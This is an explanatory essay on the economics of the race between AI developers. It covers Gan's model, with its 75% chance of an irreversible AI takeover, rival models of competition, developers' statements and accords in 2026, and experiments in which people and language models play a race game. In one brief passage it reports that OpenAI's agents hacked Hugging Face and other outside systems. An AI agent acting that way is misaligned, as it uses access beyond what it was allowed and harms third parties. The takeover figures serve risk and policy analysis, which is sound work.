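Gan sets the contest's strength by assuming that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, rather than by estimating it from market evidence. At the resulting speed, a month's delay would be worth 8.3%, and Gan makes the contest just strong enough to explain why developers refuse it. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest.

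The catastrophe figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which contains proposals for regulating American developers. It acknowledges high uncertainty and offers the numbers "for the sake of example". It supposes three companies, an 18-month takeoff at full speed and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which government limits on risk could reduce to about 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

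Gan also refits the contest assuming a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Racing developers now refuse a month's delay worth only 1.7%, so a much weaker contest can explain their behavior. A one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds by only about 1.12, instead of 2.5. The contest's share of the gap falls to 69% if Gan removes the contest first and 20% if Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. The two cases differ only in the assumed danger, and developers who face less danger need a smaller prize to make them race.

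If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to push research past 50% in the model, even without a contest. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate is 5% to 10%, though the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Developers' own beliefs also matter. A developer that privately put the danger at 10% might race at full speed without caring who won, but an outsider who put it at 75% would conclude that the developer must find the prize irresistible.

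Impatience could have the same effect. Under Gan's formula, a developer that discounted the future at 33% a year instead of 3% would have a hurdle of about 8.3% even without a contest. A common rule would then help less, because impatient developers acting together would accept a 33% chance of catastrophe.

Revenue before the end of the takeoff period does not count, although developers already earn tens of billions of dollars a year. Including it could change the result in either direction. A developer that did less research would have more computing power to sell, but would sell weaker models for longer. A catastrophe would also cut off future revenue.

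### What survives other assumptions

The next table shows how the main results change with the prize, the length of the takeoff period and the danger. In the last row, Gan refits the strength of the contest so that racing developers still choose 50%. The other rows keep the strength the same.

| Assumption | Research share when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule | Contest's share of the gap, removed first |
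|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 50% | 75% | 6% | 91% |
| Prize is a quarter of the total value | 8% | 49% | 6% | 86% |
| Prize is three quarters of the total value | 95% | 81% | 6% | 92% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months | 95% | 77% | 10% | 91% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 33% | 66% | 4% | 91% |
| 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 50% | 25% | 4% | 69% |

The racing speed is very sensitive to the contest's strength. Halving that strength reduces the research share from 50% to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to the maximum of 95%. The model therefore cannot predict how fast real developers will go. The large benefit from a common rule is much more stable, and so is the finding that removing the contest first achieves most of that benefit. In Gan's checks on single assumptions, removing the contest first achieves 69% to 96% of the benefit, except in cases with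 a still lower chance of catastrophe. When averaged over both orders of removal, the contest's share of the benefit falls below one half only if the danger at full speed is 25% or less.

All these results require that waiting makes AI safer, and that it helps most when development is fast. In some of Gan's cases, the second condition fails over part of the range of research shares. With a nine-month takeoff, for example, a month's delay is worth most at a research share of 16%, and no contest strength would make a 50% share a stable choice. At the contest's original strength, developers race at 95% instead.

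### Publishing findings and slowing down alone

Publishing all capability findings immediately slows Gan's developers to the common-rule pace because it removes both causes of the race. More research by one developer would bring the end of the takeoff period closer for all three, so none could gain a lead. The hazard externality would also disappear. A developer that held back enough to delay everyone by a month would give up 0.25% and get the whole safety benefit instead of a third of it, so its hurdle would return to 0.25%.

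In practice, publication would fall short of this. A developer that delayed publishing would gain a temporary lead, and any research it kept private would bring back part of the contest. Foreign developers could also use the findings. Each developer would be tempted to break the arrangement by keeping its best discoveries to itself.

The AI Futures Project proposes a more limited version. Companies would have to set aside part of their computing power for safety research, perhaps 25% eventually, and publish the code and results with some exceptions. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Companies would also have to use at least 70% to serve customers, leaving at most 5% for private capability research. In Gan's model, a common limit of 5% on research would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40%, even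 without the extra safety work.

More safety research without a speed limit reduces the chance of catastrophe less, because it also makes racing safer. If all three developers raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, it would be 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House's voluntary accord on safety audits will not slow the race.

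One developer acting alone also achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. By Gan's payoff formula, the restrained developer's position is worth about a fifth less than if it had kept racing. Each rival's position more than doubles in value, because the rival is much more likely to survive and has one fewer serious competitor.

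Restraint might be easier if Gan's developers could respond to each other during the takeoff period, as the firms of Fudenberg and Koh can.

### More competitors

Adding developers makes the race faster in Gan's main case. Each newcomer brings its own computing power, but Gan assumes that the total danger at any given speed stays the same, with each developer contributing an equal share. The last column shows the hurdle under Gan's formula if each developer instead adds as much danger as one of the original three.

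| Developers | Hurdle, same total danger | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle, each adds its own danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 7.5% |

Adding rivals hardly changes the contest itself. A developer that falls a month behind loses between 2.25% and 2.5% of its position, whether it has one rival or four. The hurdle rises with more rivals because each developer is responsible for a smaller share of the danger, half with one rival and a fifth with four. If newcomers add their own danger, each developer's responsibility stays the same and the hurdle is highest with three. In the cases Gan calculates, the chance of catastrophe still rises with every newcomer, because a catastrophe could begin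 in more places.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors make the race more dangerous, but the firms in their model face a different choice. Those firms share a fixed pool of resources and trade safety for speed, whereas Gan's developers divert computing power from customers to research and do not change safety. In *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*, a seminar summary of an earlier version, Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) explain that adding rivals has two opposing effects. Each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to hurry. But cutting corners on safety hurts a firm only if it reaches AGI first. That happens half the time with two equal firms and a tenth of the time with ten, so each firm worries less about the safety of its own system as rivals are added.

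On balance, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. This suggests that splitting an industry into more firms could be harmful even if it brought in no new money or computing power.

Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three economists work, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they can spend some of the money on safety. Above the critical market size, at which firms begin to race at an expected loss, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.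 The paper also finds that a cautious government project could help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

Polborn, the third economist, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), which found that two competitors can be the worst case. Each player in the model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe destroys everyone if the least restricted version crosses an unknown threshold. The gain from being slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two players, 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four. The gain falls because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more players.

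Polborn assumes that the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer. Adding players to this model does not dilute responsibility, because a player that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's faces all of the added danger itself. All players end up equally reckless, and the one that most wants to win determines how much restraint is possible. The effect of the number of competitors therefore depends on how their dangers combine. If Polborn's assumption holds, a merger between two careful developers would do little good.

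## What developers' conduct shows about the game they are playing

The models differ most in what a developer would do if its rivals slowed down, regardless of how many rivals it has. In a prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing and pull ahead, while in a coordination game it would slow down too. A developer that thought the danger was small would not want anyone to slow down. The table also includes a fourth case, in which the danger is so great that a leading developer would gain by slowing down alone.

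| What the developer thinks it faces | If rivals race | If rivals verifiably slow down | Wants a binding limit on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prisoner's dilemma | Races | Races | Yes |
| A coordination game | Races | Slows | Yes |
| Little danger | Races | Races | No |
| Danger that outweighs a lead | Slows, if it is ahead | Slows | Yes |

A prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game differ only in the third column, and in 2026 no developer had proof that its rivals had slowed down. Most of what developers said that year concerns the last column.

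### From Davos to the White House

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," Hassabis replied. Amodei agreed: "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and take it to suggest that each company would slow down only if its rivals did.

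But the question only compared a pause by everyone with a pause by no one. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint, with a payoff of 60 rather than 50, yet each would break it to get 66. To tell a prisoner's dilemma from a coordination game, the interviewer would have had to ask whether Google would stay paused if it could safely resume alone. Amodei added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", which could fit either game. It sounds like a worry about cheating, but a developer in a coordination game would also want proof that its rivals had stopped.

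In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Developers in the first three rows of the table would all drop such commitments if they expected their rivals to keep going, so the decision is evidence against only the fourth row. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone.

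Employees of the leading developers described the same pressure in July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. The signers included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) points out that senior executives at competing companies signed.

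John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such knowledge matters in a coordination game, where a developer needs to know that its rivals are willing to slow down, and that they know it is willing too. But most of the signers do not decide how fast their companies develop AI. They also asked only for the option of slowing down later, which someone could support even if they thought today's danger was small.

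In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he thinks, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and developers could gain this time without giving up their commercial advantage if they coordinated.

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Altman also matched Anthropic's one unilateral commitment, which was to admit outside evaluators. Of the year's events, this matching commitment came closest to what a coordination game predicts, because one developer took a step and another followed. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might have done the same, since admitting evaluators does not require a company to give up any of its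 lead.

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it is not legally binding. Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

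A developer in any row of the table could therefore have signed the accord. One that saw little danger might have signed in the hope of avoiding stricter rules. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation, including speed limits, to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A developer that saw little danger would not normally ask for a law to slow itself down, though it might if the law would hurt its competitors more.

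### Who would gain from a slowdown

Several critics suspect that. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that the word "frontier" in the September essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

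Anthropic has a commercial position to protect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, then called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. That would hold back Chinese developers, including those that publish their models' weights.

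This explanation works less well for Altman and Musk, who would be helping a competitor stay ahead. But a company that is behind can also gain from a slowdown if it expects to catch up during it. Musk has a further interest, because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centers. Since both leaders and followers can have selfish reasons to favor a slowdown, their support does not show that either fears a catastrophe.

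A selfish motive does not show that the fear is insincere. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about profits, and they still slow down together when the danger to those profits is large enough. The critics' argument is more useful for judging particular proposals. A rule that limited how fast the largest companies could advance would burden those companies, while a rule that stopped newcomers from publishing their weights would mostly burden the newcomers.

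Promises to slow down are hard to interpret even if the developers are in a coordination game. In the earlier example with AGI worth 40, a developer that deploys expects to lose 24 if its rival waits and 37 if its rival also tries to deploy. A developer that secretly intends to deploy would therefore make the same promise as an honest one, because each wants its rival to believe that both will hold back.

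A company that sincerely fears AI may still find racing more profitable. Trent reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10%. A figure close to 10% implies a hazard of about 1% a year. In the earlier example from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with a 10% discount rate, firms would rather race together than pace together if the hazard was below about 1.7% a year. The company's employees could reasonably disagree with racing, since they would lose their lives as well as their shares.

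Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and observes that Amodei is "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The observation is fair, but we can tell little from it about which game developers are playing, because a developer that expected its rivals to keep racing would want the money from an IPO in either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game.

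Karpf's objection to the evaluators matters more. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a coordination game reliable information might be enough without penalties.

### What developers gave up

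Actions that cost a company money or time are better evidence than statements, and there were some in 2026. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In August, Berkowitz reports, OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity risks. (Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June does not count, because the government ordered it.)

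However, withholding a model is different from slowing down. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos but could still use the model in its own research, which might even have increased its lead. It was also worried largely about misuse, for which a developer can expect lawsuits and angry customers. Its caution therefore fits the standard game, in which a player who moves too soon bears a private loss, at least as well as a game in which all players share a catastrophe.

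OpenAI's decision is more interesting because it concerned development and did not depend on a promise from anyone else. It seems to contradict the prediction that a developer races for as long as its rivals do, but OpenAI also had ordinary legal and commercial reasons to be careful, because its agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much either, since Mowshowitz names Astra's quality as one reason for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter.

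Gan's main case implies that a developer loses 2.75% of what it has at stake if it alone arrives a month late. In late September, OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. If that is what it had at stake, a month's delay would cost it about $39 billion. If a company willingly accepted such a loss, that would be strong evidence that it thought the danger was very large, or that the advantage of arriving first was much smaller than Gan assumes.

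Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The sacrifice could be that large, but outsiders can't observe the lead Anthropic would otherwise have had. Anthropic also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei has found that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If so, developers compete partly on safety, which the models mostly leave out. But Amodei concedes that staying ahead to have this influence also accelerates the whole field.

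Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was meanwhile trying to raise at least $30 billion privately, so the postponement need not have slowed its research. On the same day, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have felt they had to race, or they may not have believed the warnings.

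This ambiguity affects most of the record. A developer in any of the first three rows of the table races while its rivals race, so its speed is not evidence of which of those rows it is in. The year's conduct does count against the fourth row, since no leading developer stopped advancing to wait for safety work to catch up. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Tan's model predicts that it would not, but nobody can test the promise while Anthropic still thinks safe development is possible.

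The lack of an agreement to slow down is also weak evidence of which game developers are playing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic has suggested. Companies could therefore want to cooperate and still have no agreement. Amodei has also argued that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped. If he is right, no promise from OpenAI or Google would provide enough assurance.

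A better test would need one developer to slow down first. If evaluators confirmed that the leader had cut its research by half, and its rivals then cut theirs even though they faced no legal penalty for refusing, that would be strong evidence of a coordination game. If the rivals sped up or carried on as before, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma or that they don't believe in the danger.

### Experiments with people and language models

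In a laboratory, researchers can observe how players respond to a rival that holds back. Fernández Domingos and Han analyzed 2,888 such decisions by 338 people in their AI race experiment. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were 80–90% higher if the opponent had just done so. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a less clear effect of falling behind than its title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. For participants whose own last move had been unsafe, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step of lead.

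The payoffs help explain these choices. In each round, a safe player earns 1 against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earns 2.4 against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever has advanced further at the end wins 100, and players who tie share it. A winner then faces a chance of losing everything, equal to the group's maximum risk multiplied by the proportion of the winner's moves that were unsafe. Players who make the same choice in every round earn the following amounts on average.

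| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe development is always better, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, it is best to do what the rival does, as in a coordination game. Raising the risk from 60% to 90% makes unsafe development much worse but doesn't change the best reply to it, which may be one reason the participants behaved so similarly in the two groups.

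But players can also combine safe and unsafe moves, which again gives them an incentive to preempt. Against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe move in the first round wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only about a 12% risk of a setback and raises the player's average earnings from 59 to about 97. The rival can catch up with an unsafe move of its own, so a small attempt to get ahead can easily start a race.

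*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports results from giving the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the human participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models did so between 73% and 83% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its opponent's last move, as people did. GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded more to the level of risk.

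The models were probably not all reasoning about the game. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its choices also changed in some versions when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. The stronger models may understand the game better, but their choices are still poor evidence of what a company's executives would do.

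In both studies the setback affects only a player who wins or ties, so neither tests a shared catastrophe. A safe player who loses to an unsafe one keeps its 5.4 whatever happens to the winner. If the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, the safe player would keep only 2.2 on average in the 60% group, and playing safe would protect it less against an unsafe rival. Two safe players would still earn 59 each. An experiment with this rule could show whether a shared danger makes people hold back together or race because they expect to suffer the loss anyway.
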